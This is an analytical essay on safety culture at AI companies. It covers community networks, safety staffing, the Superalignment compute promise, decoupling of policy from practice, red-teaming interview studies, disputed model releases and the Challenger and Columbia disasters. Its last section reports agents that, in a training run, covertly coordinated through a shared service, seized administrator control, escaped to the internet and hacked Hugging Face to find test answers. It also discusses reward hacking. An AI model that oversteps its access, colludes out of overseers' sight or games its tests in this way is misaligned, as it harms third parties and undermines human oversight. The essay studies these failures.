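One illustration is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus reading group, finds the community's forums, decides to work on risks from AI and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers that community members have posted. By then, the community has influenced her moral views and career choice, and it also helps her decide which research is good. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organizations, so she may keep meeting them wherever she goes next.

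A network like this makes cooperation much easier. Transformer quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, saying it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. People who trust each other can also share results before publication, which matters when a conference takes at least three months to publish a paper. Shared jargon saves time too, because two members can discuss "scheming", meaning an AI system's pursuit of hidden aims, without first explaining why anyone would expect it.

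Researchers who share a vocabulary can skip explanations that may need checking. Researchers quoted by Transformer compared studies of AI scheming with work fifty years ago on whether apes could learn language, in which hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. They worried that a small group of overlapping authors, sincerely afraid of dangerous AI, could also read too much into a model's behavior. Outsiders have to learn the vocabulary before they can raise this concern, and insiders who raise it may be criticizing their funders, reviewers and friends.

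Research fashions can spread in the same way. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in this work "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. His explanation could be right even if the research is worthwhile. Language researchers complained that newcomers to the topic kept rediscovering existing methods.

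Academics outside AI safety also marry each other and follow fashions, and Transformer reports that overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly hand peer review to ChatGPT. The AI safety community can also change its mind, as when Google DeepMind effectively pulled back from some of its interpretability work. Transformer's article is itself a small piece of evidence that insiders can criticize the community, because the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the community's largest funders.

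For safety rules, these ties matter most when a company brings in outside reviewers. Transformer notes that the founder of the testing nonprofit METR and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Such people know what to look for and may boldly criticize a company's decisions, but they probably find it harder to notice an assumption they have shared for years with the company's own safety staff.

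### Can safety work earn status?

The community might also be part of the solution. If a researcher's closest friends admire caution, she can risk annoying the product team. A company could also make safety work prestigious by putting its best-known scientists in charge of it, so that status doesn't come only from launches. Many people want to do safety work. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's.

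In the example of the ten half-days, hiring people who believe in the mission raises the value staff put on care. A researcher who values her first half-day of care at 20 points will not give it up for 4.5. French-Owen wrote that everyone he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing. He also found more safety work there than critics had led him to expect, with many people building safety systems. They focused more on practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than on a model seeking power. He would like OpenAI to publish more of this work, which would also let the people who did it get some credit elsewhere.

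He is only one observer, and he spent a year there working on a product. Still, his account is evidence against the idea that ambitious companies fill up with people who don't care.

Incentives can also distort a sense of mission. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that majority opinion and incentives both influence what a company's staff consider reasonable. He wasn't surprised that AI companies concluded that their winning the race would be good for humanity, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Someone who believes this can work until midnight on a launch and feel that she is making the world safer. She may be right, but her sense of mission no longer gives her a reason to slow down.

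When people who disagree leave, the remaining staff become more uniform. Kokotajlo estimated that roughly 30 OpenAI employees had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 of them were left. He described those who left as individually giving up. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

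### Counting safety staff

Headcount is one measure of how much companies value safety work. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Around 200 were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI.

Olson called this a rough estimate, and the result depends heavily on what counts as safety. The count might leave out a security engineer who stops thieves from stealing a dangerous model, or a product engineer who spends a third of her time on safeguards. The percentage also depends on how many other people the company employs. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year that French-Owen worked there. If a company triples in size and its safety team only doubles, the team's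 share of the staff falls by a third.

Changes in headcount can also be misleading. Kokotajlo said that some of the researchers who stayed at OpenAI had moved to other teams, where they could continue similar projects. In 2024, OpenAI moved its Superalignment researchers, who had worked on controlling future AI systems, into its wider research division. Critics saw this as a retreat. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes suggested that the change could help, though he thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building the next model can influence it earlier, but they also face the same pressure to finish it.

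*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) instead measures the share of companies' research that concerns safety. It describes this as an accurate measurement with a dubious connection to what matters. Headcounts have the same limitation. They suggest that safety is a small specialty at these companies, but they don't show whether anyone listens to the specialists.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

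The Superalignment team is a better test of whether status can protect safety work, because OpenAI gave it high status at the start. The company announced the team in July 2023 and chose Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an experienced safety researcher, to lead it. It promised the project "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Within a year, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people.

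The team never received close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*. It got much less, through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. In 2026 Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

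The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. In the last case, OpenAI could have refused nearly every request for three years without breaking the promise. This left the managers who divided up the chips with almost complete discretion, and other teams with products to launch wanted the same chips. If OpenAI had promised a fixed number of GPU hours each quarter, everyone could at least have seen when it fell short.

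Sources told Kahn that Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days after a staff revolt. Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the team's problems with computing power got worse after that, and Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. If this is right, the team's access to the computing power it had been promised depended largely on Sutskever's standing.

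One source disagreed, saying the shortage had troubled the team from the beginning. If so, the team was short of chips even while its leader was chief scientist and sat on the board, and high status hadn't been enough to get them. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 commentary, gives a more impersonal reason: OpenAI could perhaps have kept such a promise for most of its history, but it became unsustainable as competition and the cost of new models grew. The two explanations are compatible, since a team's status matters most when chips are scarce.

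The evidence has other weaknesses. The sources were anonymous, partly because they feared for their jobs or their shares, and several may have been disappointed members of the team. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike's criticism, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, said its safety work had to keep improving and that they would put more emphasis on testing models then in development. A company could sincerely believe such testing was a better use of its chips. No one knows what the team would have achieved with the full 20%, although it published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

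## Adopting a safety policy without changing the work

OpenAI publicly promised the Superalignment team computing power, but the managers who allocated the chips apparently carried on much as before. Sociologists have an explanation for how an organization can make a commitment like this without changing its daily work, and it doesn't require anyone to have lied.

### Why organizations adopt rules and then work around them

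Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations also write procedures and create departments because society has come to regard them as proper. Most theories at the time assumed that the purpose was to coordinate work. Adopting these structures makes an organization look modern and responsible, whether or not they help. A company may set up a personnel department largely because respectable companies have one. Similarly, once laws, unions and public opinion recognize safety as an issue, organizations take on safety programs and professionals. This makes them more legitimate, which brings in resources and helps them survive.

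These structures are general, so they may not fit the particular work an organization does. A standard treatment may make little sense for a certain patient, and a safety inspector may cause intolerable delays. The organization could refuse the structure, follow it rigidly, admit that it doesn't fit, or promise to reform it later, but each option has a drawback. Admitting that a safety program doesn't suit the work, for instance, destroys the legitimacy the program brought. So the organization keeps the structure and shields the work from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

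They described several ways of doing this. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't look at it too closely. Goals become vague. A hospital, for example, undertakes to treat its patients rather than cure them, since it can always show that it treated them. Inspections become ceremonies. Employees who get along well with others become valuable, because they have to settle informally what the official rules can't.

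An organization can adopt a policy without changing its work only if people assume that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, wrote that members of an organization save one another's face by avoiding awkward subjects and overlooking anomalies. An inspection breaks this courtesy because it implies that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest. Even if the policy requires a researcher at an AI company to ask for the raw logs behind a colleague's safety test, the colleague could easily take the request as an accusation. Researchers may therefore keep a review superficial just to be polite.

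Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling where outsiders can't easily judge what an organization produces. Customers and governments can inspect each car, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate was poorly educated. Anyone can test how well an AI model codes, but few outsiders can tell whether it is safe, particularly when the risk is a rare disaster. If the theory is right, an AI company's safety procedures should drift away from its daily work more readily than its procedures for making a model useful.

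*Institutionalized Organizations* is a theoretical paper, and its examples don't show how often any of this happens. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* provides some data from finance. It followed large US corporations that adopted share buyback programs in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when they were under pressure to show control over their managers. Some carried out the programs, but at others the plans remained mostly symbolic. An announcement alone was therefore poor evidence of what a company would do. A safety policy is even harder to check, because care in testing models can't be counted the way repurchased shares can.

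### Policies that nobody follows and policies that don't work

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two gaps in organizations. A gap between policy and practice occurs when an organization adopts a policy but doesn't follow it. A gap between means and ends occurs when the organization follows the policy, but doing so doesn't achieve the intended goal. Bromley and Powell argued that researchers had concentrated on the first gap, although growing pressure on organizations to follow their policies made the second more common and more consequential.

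According to Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Bromley and Powell expected the second gap especially where results are hard to measure and where insiders champion a cause that comes from outside. Both conditions hold for AI safety. Bromley and Powell also predicted that organizations trying to monitor work whose results they couldn't see would develop more complicated internal structures, reform constantly, and divert resources from their main goal. AI companies have added advisory groups and revised their frameworks often, but they might do that in any young field where people are learning.

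One rule at xAI, which makes the Grok models, illustrates both gaps. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company's August 2025 framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. If the limit did cover coding models, the release showed a gap between policy and practice. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That release complied with the rule, but a limit that lets a model lie in nearly half the cases on a test does little for honesty.

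Ordinary testing can have the second gap too. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or worked closely with it. One had tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, writing prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. Another, at a social media platform, was responsible for part of a similar list and said that his team discussed only its assigned keywords. A tester could carefully check every term and still not notice that the model gave terrible advice to a depressed teenager, because the advice contained none of the listed terms.

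Neither gap is deceit, which requires saying something one knows to be false so that others will believe it. A company would be deceiving people if it reported two weeks of red teaming that it knew never took place. If the team spent two weeks on it but avoided questions that would have upset the engineers, the report would be literally true, and everyone involved might sincerely think that the model had passed. Meyer and Rowan insisted that the confidence people show in such ceremonies is "in no way fraudulent", and that those who believe in them often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

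Companies sometimes adopt a policy without changing the work on purpose. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) examines 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with insiders and outsiders. Companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where they responded locally, without coordination across the firm, some of the gaps were intentional and others emerged without a plan. An engineer in the red-teaming study gave an example of an intentional gap. She said her e-commerce company didn't want to be the least compliant on AI safety but aimed to be "the second least", since regulators would then probably leave it alone. This is deliberate evasion, though it doesn't necessarily involve a false statement.

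### What staff describe

Two of the interview studies concern "responsible AI", a field that deals mostly with issues such as fairness and accountability. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations, most of them in the United States. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and observed workshops and training programs.

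The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found product teams agreeable, but they lacked the authority to make anyone change a product. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would stand up for her team when it got in the way of a launch. Ethics staff therefore relied on charm and diplomacy. One man asked around to learn whose opinion carried weight on each product team before he presented his results. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help engineers make a better product. Meyer and Rowan predicted much the same behavior where formal rules don't coordinate the work.

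Some colleagues did not know the ethics staff existed. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. A director at another large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and problems rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

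Late testing gives people a strong reason to resist the findings. In the red-teaming study, 11 participants said that testing began after developers had built the software, and four mentioned cases where it began just before release. By then a serious flaw can mean rebuilding the product. Two organizations had done red teaming on paper, but the people in charge tried to limit it. One tester recalled that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid a lot of trouble later. Another team managed to pause the sensors that fed an AI weather forecasting system. Its leaders had at first liked the fake disaster reports that the testers generated and considered using them for social media promotion, but they later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

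Status makes this harder. On one government project in the study, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and on another the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a basic flaw has to tell people far above her that their design is wrong. Ren and colleagues also write that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs where that training suggests, which makes them less creative. Friendly relations between the two teams may therefore make testing less useful, even if they make it more pleasant.

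Rakova and colleagues found that 11 of their 26 interviewees volunteered to do responsible AI work outside their official jobs. Many of the volunteers on one team had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews. Most organizations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Some employees learned to use the threat of that pressure, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem.

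When a company has a policy but no procedure for carrying it out, the risk falls on whoever takes the policy seriously. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that calling loudly for more caution was risky because nothing in the process provided for it. Another, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Frequent reorganizations also separated staff from the allies they had spent months winning over. One intern had three bosses in three months. Many interviewees thought people from marginalized groups ran the greatest risks and often felt the strongest obligation to speak.

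A few companies had gone further and required an impact assessment at the start of each project, with a committee to review sensitive uses. Interviewees who described this usually approved of it. Others had mixed feelings about checklists but granted that a checklist could at least bring an expert into the conversation. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held, several groups wanted people at many levels to have a veto that nobody could overrule. This would give ethics staff the authority they lacked, but it was only a proposal, and the groups had no results to report.

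These studies are better at showing how decoupling happens than how common it is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice. The sample may have overrepresented the most frustrated employees or missed the most frightened ones. Participants in the red-teaming study averaged 26 years old, more than half had under a year's experience of the work, and their products included a virtual makeup app. Few interviewees in any of the studies were managers who had overruled testers, and some of those managers may have had good reasons. None of the studies focused on tests for dangerous capabilities at leading AI laboratories, where safety work may have higher status.

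### Disputed releases

The evidence from the leading companies consists mostly of individual disputes. One concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

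OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. No independent body could settle the matter before the release.

Either OpenAI departed from its policy, as the critics say, or it followed the policy as intended and the policy has a serious flaw, because a safeguard depends on an ability that the company can't reliably measure. In both cases, OpenAI was interpreting its own rule with a product ready to ship. That doesn't imply bad faith, since an honest person may find one of two possible readings more natural when everyone involved is hoping for it. OpenAI also published its doubts, though not prominently (they are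 on page 29), which counts against the idea that it was hiding them.

A dispute involving Google was more about disclosure. On February 12, 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson first told the watchdog group The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and then added that Google had done further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that newer model. Even if that is correct, Google may have done the tests and only failed to publish them.

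Gallagher's article draws on The Midas Project's own tracker of broken commitments. A watchdog has reason to look for breaches and less reason to list releases that complied, so these cases can't show how often companies follow their frameworks. A few contested releases also don't yet establish a lasting gap between policy and practice.

An earlier case involves the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed releases. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives. Before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, they had reportedly found that he had not been forthcoming with them about several issues, including a breach of the safety board's protocols. The summary doesn't describe the breach or include a reply from Altman or either company,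 so it leaves unclear whether someone skipped a review, misunderstood the procedure or had a defensible reason. If the account is correct, the lack of openness with the directors is more worrying than the breach, because directors can't correct a gap between policy and practice if the people who report to them don't mention it.

### When a policy for show starts to bind

Some policies begin as ceremony but later change the work, a process the sociologist Tim Hallett called recoupling. According to *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), he studied how teachers and school administrators brought their everyday work back into line with accountability policies. The policies seemed rational, but in the staff's dealings with one another they came to mean "turmoil".

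An AI company could expect something similar if it suddenly enforced a safety review that engineers had treated as a formality. The engineers would have planned their schedules around quick approval, so the first reviewer to apply the rule as written and reject something would probably seem unreasonable. Complaints about a safety review may therefore mean that it has begun to affect the work, but they may also mean that it is badly designed.

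Pretending to comply can also lead to real adoption. *Make Way for the Algorithms* describes a sales organization in which people disliked a new algorithmic technology, pretended to accept it, and unintentionally brought about its full adoption. A safety form that an engineer fills in only for show might have a similar effect, because it records a name, a date and a result that a new manager may believe and start to rely on.

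Employees can also turn a symbolic commitment into a real one. A company that creates an ethics team to improve its image still has to hire people for it, and many of them will believe in the job. In a few of the organizations that Rakova and colleagues studied, determined individuals persuaded leaders to make responsible AI a priority across the company, which sometimes made it easier to get resources. In several cases, the company formed a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed. These cases are evidence for recoupling, although the changes again depended on people doing extra work, sometimes at a risk to their careers.

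A published policy gives outsiders commitments they can quote. Critics could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because its framework contained a specific promise, which a company without a framework would not have made. California's SB 53 gives these policies more force, since a company can now be fined for violating a policy it may originally have written to look responsible.

The same law gives companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher writes that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. It was much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The state could therefore enforce the vague promises but not the detailed ones, which were in the voluntary policy. A company might reasonably keep experimental commitments out of a legal document so that it can change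 them without being fined, but this also makes recoupling through the courts much less likely.

### How to tell adaptation from neglect

Other gaps are best left open, because testers sometimes have good reason to adapt a rule. Suppose a framework requires two weeks of red teaming for every new model, and a team spends four days on a version that differs from the last one only in being cheaper to run. That may be a sensible use of the testers' time, but an outsider cannot tell whether the team used good judgment or was in a hurry.

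It helps to know when the team wrote down its reasons. An explanation written before the tests and approved by someone with no stake in the launch is much stronger evidence than one written after a journalist called. It also matters whether any of the exceptions went against the company's interests. A team that adapts the rule to each case should sometimes test for longer than the required two weeks. If longer and shorter tests were equally likely to be appropriate, the chance of ten exceptions in a row all being shorter would be about one in a thousand. This calculation doesn't apply if the original requirement was too strict, because most sensible exceptions would then shorten the test.

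The company could check whether the exemptions were justified by picking some of the exempted models at random, giving them the full two weeks of testing afterwards, and seeing whether the testers found anything serious that the short version had missed. If they never did, the exemptions were probably reasonable. If they often did and nobody changed the practice, that would be neglect. An investigator looking for deceit would also need to know what people believed when they signed, which usually means reading their messages or interviewing them.

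A gap between means and ends needs a different check, because everyone may be following the procedure. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that researchers of corporate responsibility should study how companies' activities affect society and the environment, not only whether companies carry them out. To check its red teaming, a company could plant a known weakness in a model without telling the testers and see whether they find it. A diligent team working from a list of five thousand forbidden words might still miss it.

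The most informative evidence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would be OpenAI's drafts and internal discussions of its framework. OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, ten months before it released the model. Its explanation is a good one if the people who wrote the rule had already agreed that the safeguards were only for models with long-range autonomy, but the critics have a much stronger case if that reading first appeared when the model was nearly ready.

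## How organizations come to accept danger while following their rules

An organization can hold every review its rules require and still approve a decision that leads to disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached this conclusion after years of studying why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called the process that led to the launch the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal what it once treated as a sign of danger.

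### Damage that became acceptable

The shuttle's booster rockets came in large steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The first ring was supposed to keep in the hot gas, and the second was a backup. Under the original design, gas should never have damaged either ring.

After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten about a twentieth of an inch into one of the primary O-rings, which were roughly a quarter of an inch thick. They blamed the putty that shielded the rings and changed how they applied it. When more damage appeared in 1984, they tested how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal. A ring missing nearly a tenth of an inch sealed even at about three times the pressure in flight. The damage so far was well within this measured limit, so NASA formally listed the erosion as an acceptable risk, a status with its own paperwork.

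Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, thought this reasoning was badly wrong. The design called for no erosion at all, so any erosion meant the engineers didn't understand the joint. He compared their confidence to that of someone who has survived the first shot in Russian roulette.

Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and launched. Before every flight, a readiness review started with the engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, and went up through several levels to NASA headquarters. Each review started from the damage that earlier reviews had accepted.

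The damage got worse in 1985, when gas on one flight burned through a primary O-ring and reached the backup. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop further flights until someone resolved the problem. He waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's last.

Suppose reviewers accept any damage that is at most 20% worse than the worst they have accepted before. No single decision looks reckless, but after ten of them the limit could be about six times what it was at the start. The reviewers would notice the change much sooner if they compared each case with the original design instead.

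A run of safe flights is only limited evidence that the risk is low. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's twenty-fifth flight. Even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of ending in disaster, the program would have had a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for the night before the launch was far below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints. That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the problem on a conference call. Thiokol recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F, their temperature on the coldest flight so far, when a lot of soot had got past the first rings.

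NASA's managers objected that the existing rules allowed launches in air as cold as 31°F, and that Thiokol was proposing a new limit hours before liftoff. They also pointed out that gas had leaked on one of the warmest flights. This made the link with cold look weak, but only because the engineers had left out the flights without damage. When the commission later included all the flights, it found damage on all four with rings below 65°F and on three of the twenty warmer ones.

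Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw they weren't persuading anyone. A senior manager then told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company changed its recommendation, and nobody on the call objected when NASA asked whether anyone disagreed.

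### Why the launch was not a case of rule-breaking

Vaughan found that waivers like Mulloy's were a legitimate step in NASA's procedures, with their own requirements, and that managers had met those requirements. Before she learned the procedures, the waivers had looked to her like violations. She had studied corporate misconduct, and at first she suspected something similar to the story people often tell, in which managers knew the seals might fail and broke the rules to stay on schedule.

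The conference call also followed the rules in most respects. The managers demanded numerical evidence, as reviewers at NASA always did. They wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice, so they obtained a signed recommendation. Engineers who worried about the seals had supported earlier flights in the same kind of reviews. Vaughan concluded that engineers and managers had mostly conformed to the rules and to the expectations of their workplace.

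Vaughan gave two further reasons why nobody stopped the process. Schedules and budgets were such an ordinary part of engineering at NASA that people made compromises without feeling they had done anything wrong. Each level of review also received a shorter summary than the level below it, so senior officials saw conclusions without the doubts behind them. She called this second problem structural secrecy, and it can happen without anyone hiding anything.

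The sociologist Charles Perrow thought her account put too much weight on culture and too little on power. In his view, managers used their power to overrule the engineers. Perrow's explanation fits the half-hour at Thiokol well, but it doesn't explain why so many people, including engineers, had approved flights with damaged seals in the years before.

The paperwork for an AI company's safety framework can be complete even as the danger grows. An auditor who checked in 1985 whether the right people had signed each waiver would have found that they had. She would have learned more by reading the waivers in order and checking whether each one accepted something worse than the last.

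### Drift without a decision

NASA's managers had to sign something each time they accepted more risk. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how work can become more dangerous without any such decision. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured a workplace as a space bounded by several limits. If the work costs too much, the organization fails, and if it takes too much effort, the staff can't keep up. Another limit is the point at which the work stops being safe.

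Within these limits, people try out slightly different ways of doing their jobs. Managers push them toward cheaper methods, and they themselves prefer easier ones. Both pressures tend to move the work away from the limits on cost and effort and toward the limit on safety. People notice immediately when a change saves them an hour, but they usually can't tell that it has also made an accident slightly more likely.

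Extra layers of protection can make this worse. If one person skips a check and another check catches the error, nothing happens, and the first person learns that skipping was harmless. Meanwhile, someone else may have relaxed the second check for similar reasons. One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The people who made decisions about the ship, the harbor and the timetable each dealt with their own part of the problem, and none could easily see how the parts would combine.

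Kroll and colleagues describe a similar "drift towards failure" and connect it with the low value that organizations place on maintenance, including maintaining the discipline to follow a procedure when it seems unnecessary. As a rule of thumb, they advise investigators to assume that the people involved acted in good faith on the information they had.

Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter the drift, but only while they continued. He preferred to make the limit visible to the people doing the work. For testers at an AI company, that could mean a running count of the safeguards that are switched off, with how long each has been off. His model's weakness is that it fits almost any accident in hindsight, but nobody can use it to tell how far away the limit is today.

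### Columbia

The 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia comes closest to testing whether new rules can stop normalization. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joints, replaced managers, changed its launch procedures and set up a new safety office at headquarters. The joints never failed again, and the next 87 flights returned safely.

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle disintegrated on its way home on February 1, killing its crew of seven. As with the O-rings, the original design requirements prohibited the problem. The tank was not supposed to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which investigators had usable pictures. NASA had gradually come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. When a large piece came off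 in October 2002, managers let the next shuttle fly while engineers looked into the cause.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get the military to photograph its wing for damage. Managers asked whether there was a mandatory requirement for the pictures, which was hard to establish without knowing how bad the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that this reversed the normal burden of proof, because engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe when somebody should have had to show that it was safe. Much the same had happened on the call before the Challenger launch.

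The board concluded that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. The agency had repaired the part that failed and rewritten procedures, but the pressures behind its decisions remained. The shuttle program's budget had shrunk. Managers were also working toward a February 2004 deadline for the space station, and a screen saver counted down to it.

The Columbia investigators found the pattern Vaughan had described, which is good but not conclusive evidence that the changes after Challenger didn't address the cause. Vaughan advised the board and contributed to its comparison of the two accidents, so the finding is less surprising. The new rules might also have prevented other accidents that nobody knows about. But Columbia does show that an organization can normalize danger even after a disaster has shown it the risk of doing so.

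### The intrusion into Hugging Face

No one has yet studied an AI company as closely as Vaughan studied NASA. The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, for which California is suing OpenAI. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the intrusion on August 26. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research released 91 pages of their own the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

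The trouble started two months earlier, in a May 8 training run that OpenAI describes in its technical report. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible. It tried to get around the block and failed. Within days, other agents were using a shared software service as an improvised message board, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through it.

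Around then, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and saw an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't explain how the team interpreted this or whom it told. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

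The agents then overloaded the service, and it went down on July 4. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7. By the next day agents were back on the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to their test. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were involved, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

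The advice on June 27 is the closest match to Vaughan's pattern, because people saw a sign of danger, reviewed it and let the work go on. But it would count as normalization only if later reviewers treated that decision as a precedent. On July 5, responders instead treated the activity as a security incident. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge at that point were not aware of the message board or didn't grasp what it meant. Structural secrecy seems to describe this better than normalization does, since responders had identified the message board a week earlier and the knowledge apparently didn't reach the people who needed it.

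There is a stronger case that OpenAI had got used to its models cheating. Models often find unintended ways to score well in training, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes this as a common, long-standing problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen, though some slip through. Staff who expected models to cheat could easily have taken the message board for another familiar nuisance. This is only a guess about what they thought, but that view would have been fairly reasonable, because most reward hacks are simple shortcuts such as looking up an answer on a public website.

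OpenAI had also put up with flaws in the test itself. Its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An impossible question is a much more serious defect when a model can break out and look for the answer elsewhere than when it can only fail.

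Other conditions look like the drift that Rasmussen described. Many research tasks shared one set of login details for the software service. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, and the software it used elsewhere to monitor models' written reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

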